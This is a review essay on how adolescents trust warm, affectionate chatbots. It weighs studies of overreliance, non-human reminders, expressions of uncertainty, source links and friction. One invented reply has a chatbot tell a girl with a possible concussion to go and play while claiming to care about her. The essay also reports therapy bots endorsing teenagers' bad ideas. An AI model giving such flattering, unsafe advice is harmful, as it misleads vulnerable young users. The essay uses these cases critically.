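Adolescents are unusually sensitive to what their peers think of them. *Consider the Source* (Lourenco, Decker and colleagues, 2015) cites research linking this sensitivity to reckless driving, drug use and crime. A chatbot that says it cares offers a kind of acceptance without the risk of rejection, which should appeal to a 12-year-old whose classmates ignore her. According to Epley and colleagues' theory of anthropomorphism, people who lack company are also quicker to see a mind in a machine. These are good reasons to expect adolescents to like a warm chatbot and feel close to it, but weaker reasons to expect them to believe it, since people can be fond of a friend without trusting the friend's advice.

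Children start judging whom to believe long before adolescence. From about the age of four they prefer to learn from people who have been right before, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, but they also favour people who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged four to six trusted a voice assistant's explanations over another child's, even when the explanations only restated what they were supposed to explain.

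In *The Minds That Matter*, children chose between a robot that could think and one that could feel. From about seven and a half, they trusted the thinking robot more on factual questions, and this preference grew stronger with age. In a social task, they chose the two equally often. If the trend continues, most adolescents know that a machine can have feelings without being knowledgeable. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, adults who thought a language model had feelings didn't take more of its advice, which suggests that they know this too. A chatbot's affection might therefore have little influence on what a teenager believes about algebra, but more on what she believes about a quarrel with a friend.

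Many young people know little about how chatbots work. Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note evidence in *Almighty ChatGPT?* that young students may think generative AI is all-knowing. When ChatGPT was still fairly new, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* that 26 middle-school girls trusted it too much at first, though their views shifted during a workshop.

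But someone who can't explain how AI works may still notice its mistakes. In June 2025, Education Week reported on 43 American students about to enter grades 6 to 9, who were well aware that AI gets facts wrong. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students got better with practice at spotting AI systems posing as their classmates, even as the imitations became more accurate. They came to rely less on wording and more on social context. Spotting an impostor isn't the same as spotting a wrong answer, but the result suggests that young adolescents can learn not to be fooled by fluent, familiar language.

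### Learning when to ignore advice

Psychologists have tested how well young people tell good advice from bad, mostly without chatbots. *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice* (Moses‐Payne, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 107 London pupils aged 8 to 9, 12 to 13 or 16 to 17. The pupils saw a crowd of aliens in two colours for three-quarters of a second, judged which colour was more common and rated their confidence. On half the trials, a "space advisor" then gave an answer, and the pupils could change theirs. The advisor was right 70% of the time, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that pupils of every age were right about as often.

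The researchers looked at trials where the advisor disagreed with the pupil. They subtracted the rate at which pupils switched to a wrong answer from the rate at which they switched to a right one, a score closely related to discrimination. The 8- and 9-year-olds followed conflicting advice about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Both groups of adolescents did better, apparently because they could better tell when their own first answer was right.

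The improvement was modest. The difference between the youngest pupils and the 12- and 13-year-olds was barely statistically significant (p = .046), and the difference between the youngest and the 16- and 17-year-olds was not significant (p = .127). The 12- and 13-year-olds were also the most confident group, though no more accurate than the others. A 13-year-old may therefore be as good as a 17-year-old at telling which of her judgements are sounder, but still be too confident in all of them.

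This skill also requires a judgement of one's own. The pupils could form one because they had seen the aliens, but the girl with the headache has no comparable evidence, and neither would an adult who knew as little about concussion.

Lourenco and colleagues asked 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 25 adults aged 18 to 30 to learn by trial and error which of two treasure chests paid out more often. For some pairs of chests, participants first received wrong advice, either from someone near their own age or from someone of about 43. The older person's advice still biased both groups slightly after 60 rounds of contrary experience, but the peer's advice biased neither. Adolescents and adults didn't differ, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results don't support the common belief that teenagers trust whoever sounds most like a friend.

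The researchers also describe earlier work in which unattributed false advice appeared on a screen. It didn't bias children and adolescents, although advice had strongly affected adults in the same kind of task. If young people discount advice that doesn't come from a particular person, a chatbot's persona might matter more to them than to adults, because it makes the text seem to come from someone. A persona that resembles a knowledgeable adult might even persuade a teenager more than one that resembles a friend. This is a guess, since none of these participants used a chatbot.

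### Two replies to a student who felt ignored

In the main experiment on affectionate chatbots and young adolescents, *I am here for you* (December 2025), Kim, Xie and Yang recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two transcripts, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 generated both transcripts, which were almost the same length.

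The relational chatbot tells the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." It also says that it is proud of the student and has the student's back. The transparent chatbot says, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". Both encourage the student to tell the group how being ignored felt.

After reading both, the adolescents chose the chatbot they would rather use, and the parents chose one for their child.

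| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents who wanted neither. Parents were about twice as likely as adolescents to choose the transparent style, often because they wanted the chatbot to remind their child that it has no feelings. More than half of the parents still chose the affectionate style, so the gap between the generations is smaller than public debate about protecting children might suggest. Because the parents were choosing for their child rather than for themselves, the gap also doesn't measure a difference in gullibility.

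The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Adolescents' rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The affectionate style raised adolescents' feelings of closeness more than twice as much as their trust. Warmth similarly increases adults' liking more than their belief. The effect on trust also isn't obviously larger in adolescents than in adults. The affectionate style raised adolescents' trust by about 8% of the scale, while going from minimal to maximal warmth raised trust by about 10% of the scale among the mostly young adults in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because those adults talked to a live chatbot about other subjects.

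Kim and colleagues report that helpfulness did not differ significantly between the styles (p = .082) and conclude that adolescents found both about equally helpful. This conclusion overrates the transparent chatbot. The difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust, and it would be statistically significant in a simple comparison of the published averages. The paper's non-significant result probably reflects how the researchers' model adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender.

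The finding on trust also needs care. When the researchers adjusted for further factors, such as how often the adolescents used ChatGPT, they reported that the effects on human-likeness, likability and closeness held up, but they didn't list trust among them. In a simple comparison of averages, trust was still higher for the relational chatbot, so the difference is probably real in this sample, but it is small.

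Trust was also measured with a single item, a scale from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". A 12-year-old who has just read about a classmate's hurt feelings may take trust to mean relying on the chatbot to be kind or to keep a secret. Her answer is weak evidence of whether she would trust what it says about concussion.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, scoring 51.3 against 44.9 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6), and their parents rated their family relationships lower (46.6 against 51.9). The two groups did not differ significantly in depressive symptoms, which the parents also rated.

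Two-thirds of the adolescents who expressed a view preferred the relational style, and their anxiety was about average. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent style were unusual in being calmer than most. This doesn't fit the common reading that affectionate chatbots attract troubled adolescents. The study also can't show whether anxiety leads adolescents to prefer affection, since a third factor such as parenting could influence both. Nor does it follow that anxious adolescents are easier to mislead, since they might prefer the kinder chatbot and still double-check its advice.

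The experiment's main limitation is that neither chatbot gave wrong advice, so it measured trust but not calibration. The extra trust in the relational chatbot may have been a mistake, harmless, or even an improvement. The adolescents were also reading someone else's conversation, and seeing both styles side by side may have made the difference between them seem larger.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of kind wording from that of claims to have feelings, because the relational chatbot used both. The transparent chatbot sounds stiff, especially when it calls itself "it", and some adolescents may have rated it lower because of the writing. Someone who favors warm but honest chatbots could fairly ask for a third transcript that is as friendly as the relational chatbot's and as candid as the transparent one's.

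Trust in the relational chatbot fell slightly with age (a correlation of −0.147). This implies that a typical 15-year-old rated it about half a point lower than a typical 11-year-old, a bigger difference than the one between the two styles. Age had no significant link with how human the chatbot seemed. The researchers didn't report whether style affected trust less among the older children.

### Older students who treat chatbots as tools

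Older adolescents can be much less impressed by a chatbot's affection. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 152 students in Shanghai, whose mean age was almost 16, and interviewed 15 experienced users aged 16 to 19. The interviewees used chatbots mainly for schoolwork, such as fixing code or finding material for essays. One 16-year-old said that if she had chosen B on a question she was unsure of and the chatbot answered D, she would "definitely believe it."

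They were far more sceptical of its emotional talk. An 18-year-old thought unconditional agreement offered only "short-term, temporary, and unreliable emotional value", because conflict is part of a real relationship. Another objected when the interviewer asked whether the chatbot "tries its best" to help, because the phrase made it sound human. A third said she wouldn't turn to a chatbot with a serious emotional problem.

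These students kept their trust in a chatbot's answers separate from their trust in its affection, as functional specificity requires. They were less good at judging how far to trust the answers. Fourteen of the 15 had received unsatisfactory replies, including invented references, but most kept using the chatbots and many blamed the way they had phrased the question. Students who blame themselves for a chatbot's mistakes won't learn how often it makes them, and can end up trusting it too much even if its tone isn't warm.

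The interviews match only part of the survey. Qiu and colleagues describe the students' trust as relatively high, but the average score was about 36, the midpoint of a scale from 12 to 60. Interviewees may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they confide in a chatbot. They were under heavy exam pressure, and their parents and teachers encouraged them to use AI for study but gave them almost no guidance about other uses. A lonely 12-year-old in the United States may use a chatbot quite differently.

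In the Shanghai survey, social anxiety had no overall relationship with trust in chatbots, but among students older than about 16 and a half, the more anxious ones trusted chatbots less. Perhaps anxious adolescents are drawn to affectionate chatbots at 12 and grow wary by 17. But the researchers looked for this age difference only after most of their main hypotheses had failed, so another study needs to confirm it.

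Australian students trusted a chatbot no more when they could talk to it freely than when they chose from menus. Charles, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*, asked 224 students with a mean age of 16.8 to play characters who needed help with problems such as cyberbullying. Each student used both versions. Overall trust averaged 3.48 out of 5 for the conversational version and 3.56 for the menu version, and 63% of students clicked a link to a support service in each. Of the students, 39% wanted the conversational chatbot to have a persona, such as a name or a face, 34% didn't, and the rest were unsure.

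Both versions gave prepared answers in plain English and neither was affectionate, so the study is evidence about conversation, not warmth. It also suggests a risk of too little trust. Among students who used the conversational chatbot, those who clicked a support link had given it an average trust score of 3.68, compared with 3.14 for those who didn't. The links led to real services that could have helped someone in the character's position. The students were playing a role, and trust may not have caused the clicks, but a teenager who distrusts a good helpline chatbot can miss out on important help.

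Young adults, if anything, trust chatbots less than older adults do. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 American adults from four generations. Those aged 18 to 26 found a simulated chatbot less human-like than older people did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that growing up with technology makes people too trusting of it.

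Yet their lower trust didn't protect them from human-like cues. Answers again seemed more accurate when spoken aloud, and the researchers found no sign that this effect differed between generations. If adolescents resemble these young adults, a teenager could distrust AI and still find an answer more convincing in a human-sounding voice.

Other comparisons among adults are mixed. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 56 younger and 74 older adults didn't differ significantly in their trust in AI, although far more of the younger ones had used a chatbot. Low trust also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), the youngest adults distinguished least between correct and misleading explanations.

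None of this evidence applies directly to 13-year-olds. Cohn and colleagues' youngest group were teenagers or adults when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, while today's 13-year-olds were about nine. A difference between generations could come from age or from what people were used to as children, and only studies that follow the same people as they grow up can separate the two.

### When the machine is wrong

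The most direct measurement of adolescents' overreliance comes from *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), a study in which high-school seniors worked on math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones.

The students put a lot of trust in an adviser that was no more accurate than chance, but adults often do as badly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adults' final answers matched ChatGPT's wrong first answer in 9 of 13 cases. Adults accepted 80% of wrong answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment and an estimated 35% from the neutral chatbot in the quiz about tigers and mosquitoes. The tasks differ too much to rank the age groups, but the students' 52% is well within the adult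 range.

Mathematics lessons also show that students can accept an answer without believing it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that high-school students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its flawed answers without fully understanding the material, according to PsyPost.

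The researchers think the students were using the chatbot as a "crutch", though The Hechinger Report adds that the chatbot's errors may have contributed. A student who wants to finish her homework may copy an answer she half suspects is wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students who copy from them would get fewer wrong answers but might learn just as little.

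The clearest contrast with adults comes from a study of robots and much younger children. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people say aloud which of three lines matches another in length. Three small humanoid robots answered first, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all chose the same wrong line. Adults went along with people who had been told to do this, but not with the robots. Children aged 7 to 9 who heard the robots did worse on those trials than children who worked alone, and 74% of their errors matched the robots' answers.

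The children could see the correct line, so they had the information they needed. They may have been unwilling to contradict the robots, or may have assumed that machines brought in by an adult must be right. A chatbot on a phone puts less pressure on a child than three robots at a table, but it also answers questions that she can't settle by looking.

Vollmer and colleagues call for tests with older children to find the age at which people stop conforming to robots. Moses‐Payne and colleagues' results suggest that much of the improvement in handling advice comes by 12 or 13, but the advice in their study didn't come from a machine. An 11-year-old may still be much like the children who followed the robots. There is much less reason to think a 17-year-old is, but a law that applies equally to everyone under 18 will treat them the same.

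### Which claims hold up

There is good evidence that young children sometimes follow a machine's wrong answers when adults don't. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives fairly good evidence that 11-to-15-year-olds feel closer to an affectionate chatbot than to a transparent one, and weaker evidence that they trust it a little more. High-school students accept many wrong answers, but nobody has shown that they accept more than adults would in the same task.

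The most important claim for an age limit is that warmth leads adolescents to accept more wrong answers than it leads adults to accept. This is an inference from adolescents' feelings about affectionate chatbots and tentative evidence that adults agree more with cheerful ones. It is reasonable for a lonely 11-year-old asking about friendship but rather weak for a 17-year-old asking about chemistry. The belief that anxious adolescents are the easiest to mislead is also an inference, because Kim and colleagues measured which chatbot they preferred, not what they believed.

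Adolescents might deserve more protection than adults even if they were no easier to mislead. A 13-year-old has less money, less freedom to see a doctor by herself and fewer people she can ask, so the same mistake may be harder for her to put right. Lawmakers could accept this argument without evidence that adolescents are more gullible, because it concerns the consequences of being misled.

To test the claim about warmth, researchers would need to include both adolescents and adults in a randomised trial of plain and warm chatbots. The result that matters is a difference between two differences:

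Extra effect on adolescents = (plain − warm discrimination among adolescents) − (plain − warm discrimination among adults)

A positive number would mean that warmth damages adolescents' judgement more than adults'. Researchers should calculate it separately for early and late adolescents, because an average across ages 11 to 17 could hide a large effect at 11 and none at 17. They should also measure anxiety and loneliness beforehand, to see whether these predict who believes wrong answers.

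A test of general knowledge would make adults look less gullible than adolescents merely because adults know more about most subjects and would recognise more errors. A study comparing the two groups could avoid this by asking about an invented animal or the rules of an invented sport, which neither group would know anything about. It would also need questions about personal problems, where a chatbot's affection seems most likely to influence adolescents.

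Researchers could use bad advice from real chatbots to test whether adolescents are more easily misled than adults. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, ten therapy chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 bad ideas that fictional teenagers put to them. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. No adolescents took part, so researchers don't know how many would have recognised this as bad advice. They could show adolescents and adults a warm or plain version of one of these nine replies and ask what the girl should do.

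Such a study would have to be large, because comparing two effects takes more people than measuring one. If warmth lowered adolescents' discrimination by 0.08 more than adults', researchers would need about 400 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each person sees ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and that people vary as much as in the calculation for a trial of warmth alone. If the difference were only 0.04, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group.

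Data already collected could provide a first clue. The parents in Kim and colleagues' experiment also rated both chatbots for trust and closeness, but the researchers analysed only the adolescents' ratings. Comparing the two sets would show whether affectionate language raises trust more in 11-to-15-year-olds than in their own parents, though not which group accepts more wrong answers.

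## Which design changes bring trust closer to reliability

A design change brings trust closer to reliability if it leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Making people suspicious of everything doesn't achieve this. In the invented example, a user of the warm chatbot accepts 76 of its 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. If a warning makes her reject a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong answers she would have accepted, she accepts 57 right answers and about 10 wrong ones, and her discrimination falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The warning might still be worth having for advice about head injuries, but for homework it would probably do her more harm than good.

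Researchers have rarely applied this test to adolescents, and hardly ever with a warm chatbot. Most experiments that counted right and wrong answers tested adults with a neutral system, while many experiments with young people only asked how much they trusted a machine.

### Statements that the system is not human

The simplest change is to tell users they are talking to software that has no feelings. If warmth misleads people because they mistake it for good intentions, telling them this might stop them from giving a chatbot the benefit of the doubt they would give a friend.

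The best experiments on this used children and a small humanoid robot called Nao. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch schoolchildren aged 8 and 9 each spend about 12 minutes with the robot, which chatted, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained what the robot lacked. After the story, for example, she said the story was already in the robot's computer and that robots can only say what is in their computer. With the other half, she made unrelated remarks, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons and wizards.

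The explanations lowered the children's rating of how human the robot was from 3.53 to 2.22 out of 5, and their trust from 4.33 to 3.89. They felt about as close to the robot as the other children did (3.75 against 3.89, a difference that could easily be chance).

The researchers defined trust as belief in another's benevolence and honesty, so the lower score doesn't show that the children would have rejected a wrong answer. The scores also varied much more among children who heard the explanations (a standard deviation of 0.94, compared with 0.53), so some children probably lost a lot of trust while others lost none.

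A chatbot usually has to make such statements about itself, with no adult in the room. *Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10. Children felt less close to a robot and trusted it less when it told them that it was a machine and lacked human mental capacities. But in another experiment, with 168 children aged 7 to 10, van Straten, Peter and Kühne found that the robot's description of itself changed neither closeness nor trust. Letting the children see that a person was controlling the robot didn't change them either. Children who saw this did think the robot was less independent and less human, so a child can evidently learn what a machine is without trusting it less.

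These children were younger than most chatbot users, and none of them had to decide whether an answer was right.

Labels for teenagers can even backfire. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, randomly assigned 60 students aged 15 to 18 in Henan, China, to see social media content with no label, a simple AI label or a detailed one. Some of the content was bots' replies to posts, including posts about personal feelings. The simple label, "AI social bots", raised the students' trust in the bots. The detailed label, which added that a large language model produced the replies automatically, slightly lowered it. On news posts with AI-generated pictures, the simple label reduced trust.

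These results are tentative because each group had about 20 students, but they have a plausible explanation. The paper cites a survey in which 87% of the Chinese public said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. If a teenager thinks highly of AI, telling her that a reply comes from AI may make her trust it more.

Warnings can also fail to change trust, or lower it too broadly. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment with about 600 people in which a disclaimer made no significant difference to trust in AI-generated information. A stronger message, shown in advance to discredit AI as a source, lowered trust in AI-generated information generally. Unless people can also tell which information is wrong, the result is the blanket suspicion described in the example above.

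### The argument over reminders

New York and California have passed laws that require some chatbots to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could hurt the people they are meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper.

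They first point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human, and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so can't judge them, tease them or turn their school against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to whatever they confide in, so reminding them that a chatbot isn't human could strengthen the attachment. Telling an isolated person that her one source of support isn't human may also make her feel even more alone, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

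The first point is convincing, and the 8- and 9-year-olds who felt just as close to the robot after 14 explanations support it. The second is weaker. If reminders fail because users already know the chatbot isn't human, hearing it again seems unlikely to make them confide much more. The possible distress deserves to be taken seriously, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers mention one young person's final message before a suicide, which can't show how reminders affect isolated users in general. Theirs is an opinion paper, and measuring the risk would require a trial.

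The argument is also mostly about attachment, and a reminder could make users more careful about advice even if it didn't reduce their attachment. In the 2020 robot experiment, trust fell but closeness didn't, though the trust measured was in the robot's good intentions.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they want research on when a chatbot should give them. The wording probably matters as well as the timing. The girl with the headache already knows she is talking to an AI, so "A chatbot can't examine you" would be more useful to her than "I am an AI" because it explains why she shouldn't rely on this particular answer. It is also much less likely to sound like a rejection. Researchers could compare the two sentences, and they should measure loneliness and distress as well as acceptance of wrong answers.

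### Kind wording without claims to care

A developer could instead leave out statements that suggest feelings or a relationship, such as "I care about you" and "I'll always be here", and keep the considerate wording. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) catalogues many such edits. It cites Chien and Danks's warning that phrases like "I strive to provide" may mislead users about what a system can do.

There is much less evidence about which of these edits matter. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared human-like descriptions of AI systems with plain ones by asking people which system they would personally trust. People chose the system whose description implied it could think in 56.5% of 642 choices. They chose systems whose descriptions implied agency or used biological metaphors only about 47% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. This suggests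 that "understands" may be a more important word to remove than "helps". But the study tested descriptions of systems, and a chatbot's own words to a worried teenager could have quite different effects.

In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated simulated companion chatbots. Claims about the chatbot's relationship with the user lowered liking, affective trust (based on feelings) and cognitive trust (based on judgements of ability). Statements that the chatbot was an AI also lowered liking and cognitive trust.

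If this is right, removing "You mean so much to me" could make some people trust a chatbot's answers more. That would help when the answers are right, but it would also make people more likely to believe wrong ones. The effect may not extend to teenagers. Companion-like behaviour did not significantly affect the ratings given by the younger half of the participants, and the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the affectionate chatbot. Neither experiment included wrong answers.

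Nobody has shown that removing only a chatbot's claims to care helps people catch errors. The case for removing promises doesn't depend on such evidence, because a chatbot that stops making promises it may not keep becomes more reliable in that respect, even if users judge its other statements as they did before.

A chatbot's behavior can also imply a promise. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions, proposes a "companion harness", a set of controls around the model. It suggests testing whether users do better when they control what the companion remembers, when its role is limited, and when they can leave without emotional pressure. These tests should count benefits, such as emotional support and contact with people who can help, as well as harms. The paper also warns that giving users more ownership of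 a companion might strengthen their attachment or make losing it feel more personal. A teenager who has spent months editing a character's memories may be less willing to doubt it.

### Saying how sure the answer is

A chatbot can vary how much uncertainty it expresses from answer to answer, whereas a statement about its nature stays the same. If it expresses doubt mostly when it is wrong, users can reject more of its errors and still accept its good answers. Hedging every answer does not help them decide which ones to check.

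People respond strongly to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), how often people relied on an answer depended on the phrase that introduced it.

| Opening phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little. But the difference between the first phrase and the last is very large. Getting a model to express doubt at the right moments is therefore a powerful way for developers to calibrate trust, and letting it sound certain when it is wrong could do a lot of harm.

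In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, adults answered medical questions with help from a fictional search system. When the system began with "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", seemed to have effects in the same direction, but they were weaker and not statistically significant.

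This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove the word "I", because the more human-sounding phrase may be the more useful one. *Dehumanizing Machines* quotes research suggesting that first-person expressions of confidence may make people rely too much on a machine. A developer could therefore partly solve the problem by letting the chatbot write "I'm not sure" but not "I'm sure".

A chatbot's expressions of doubt also need a basis, and the model's internal probabilities can provide one. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' confidence in their answers, measured from these probabilities, with people's confidence after reading the answers. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence,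 which its usual wording hadn't conveyed, people became better at telling which answers were likely to be right.

Displaying a confidence percentage may not be enough. In the food-choice experiment described below, telling people that "The AI is X % confident in its suggestion" worked no better than an explanation alone.

All of this evidence comes from adults or unspecified participants, and from systems that weren't designed to be warm. Affection could weaken an expression of doubt. If a chatbot writes "I'm not totally sure, but I believe in you and you've got this!", a 13-year-old may well remember only the encouragement.

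### An illustration: one reply, rewritten

The following replies are invented. Suppose that the girl wakes up on Saturday without a headache and asks the chatbot whether she can play after all. A warm but dangerous chatbot might write:

> "Yay, I'm so happy for you! No headache means you're good to go. I care about you so much, and I'll always be here for you. Now go and smash it!"

A better reply could be just as kind:

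> "It must be a relief that the headache has gone, and it's hard to miss a match you've been looking forward to. Please don't play today, though, because a concussion can still be healing after the pain stops. A chatbot can't check whether you have one, so a doctor needs to do that before you play again. Could you show this to a parent now and ask them to call the doctor? If the headache comes back and gets worse, or you vomit or feel confused, tell them straight away, because you'd need emergency care."

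The change in advice matters most. If a developer had removed only the affection from the first reply, it would still have advised her to go out and play. The second reply keeps the sympathy but drops the claims to have feelings and the promise to stay.

The second reply is uncertain about the diagnosis but firm about what to do. Saying "I'm not sure whether you should play" would be humbler, but it would leave the decision to a girl who badly wants to play. The second reply also sends her to a parent, because she is afraid her coach will drop her. Nobody has tested whether 13-year-olds would follow this reply more often than the first, and some would surely prefer the first.

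### Sources and contradictions

Unlike statements of uncertainty, links to sources let a user check an answer without trusting the chatbot's estimate of its own accuracy. The best test is an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The researchers registered their plans in advance, then gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each response included an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

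| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Some of the figures for discrimination are negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often sounded more plausible than the truth. Adding sources to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Explanations made people more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike.

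Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the more realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. The benefit of sources is smaller in this comparison. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 2. People who saw an explanation may have felt that they had already checked the answer, and the researchers suggest placing sources above the explanation.

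Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for all of the difference.

The links also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although people accepted fewer of the wrong answers. If measured only by questionnaire, the links would have appeared to make things worse.

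These sources were mostly accurate and relevant. Links to pages that don't exist or don't support a chatbot's answer could make an error more convincing. The experiment included no adolescents and no warm chatbot. For a 13-year-old, one page about concussion written for young players would probably be more useful than six links to medical journals.

Contradictions are another clue that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

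None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so this experiment couldn't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers. In their later experiment with videos about language models, Chen and colleagues included contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers. Contradictions lowered acceptance by 23 percentage points in the main analysis, which averaged across right and wrong answers. Some of that drop may have come from people rejecting right answers.

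A chatbot could generate several answers to the same question in the background and tell the user when they disagree. This would help even if each answer was smooth and consistent on its own, as wrong answers from better models are likely to be. It wouldn't help with an error the model makes every time.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Friction is anything that makes a user stop and think before following a system's advice. Doctors use checklists and pauses in diagnosis for the same purpose. Zana Buçinca and colleagues call these devices cognitive forcing functions and tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

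The study analysed data from 199 American adults, whose average age was 37. They looked at pictures of meals and tried to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first and could then change their minds, or had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion.

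When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without friction and 48% with it. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time without friction and 27% with it. The three kinds of friction didn't differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over a short wait.

People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases. Friction therefore restored a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes.

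Friction may also have made people more likely to reject correct suggestions. Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with friction (57%) and without it (56%). Since they did much better with friction when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that their acceptance of right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. Their discrimination would then still have improved, from about 0.08 to 0.19.

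People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from friction on the most demanding measure, finding both the right ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoy hard thinking less, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient alone. But the people who most need to slow down may benefit least from friction on difficult problems.

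None of the participants in this experiment were adolescents, and the AI had no persona. Friction might suit a warm chatbot, because "What do you think you should do?" is something a kind adult would ask. The girl would have to think about her headache before she saw the answer. But friction works by making people use what they know, and she knows little about concussion. After typing "I think I'm fine", she might become more reluctant to change her mind. If someone may need an ambulance, a chatbot should never make her wait 30 seconds or answer a question first.

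### Teaching adolescents how chatbots fail

Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that friction at the moment of decision improves medical diagnosis more than education does. Trials with teenagers give some support to doubts about education, at least when it means reading a text.

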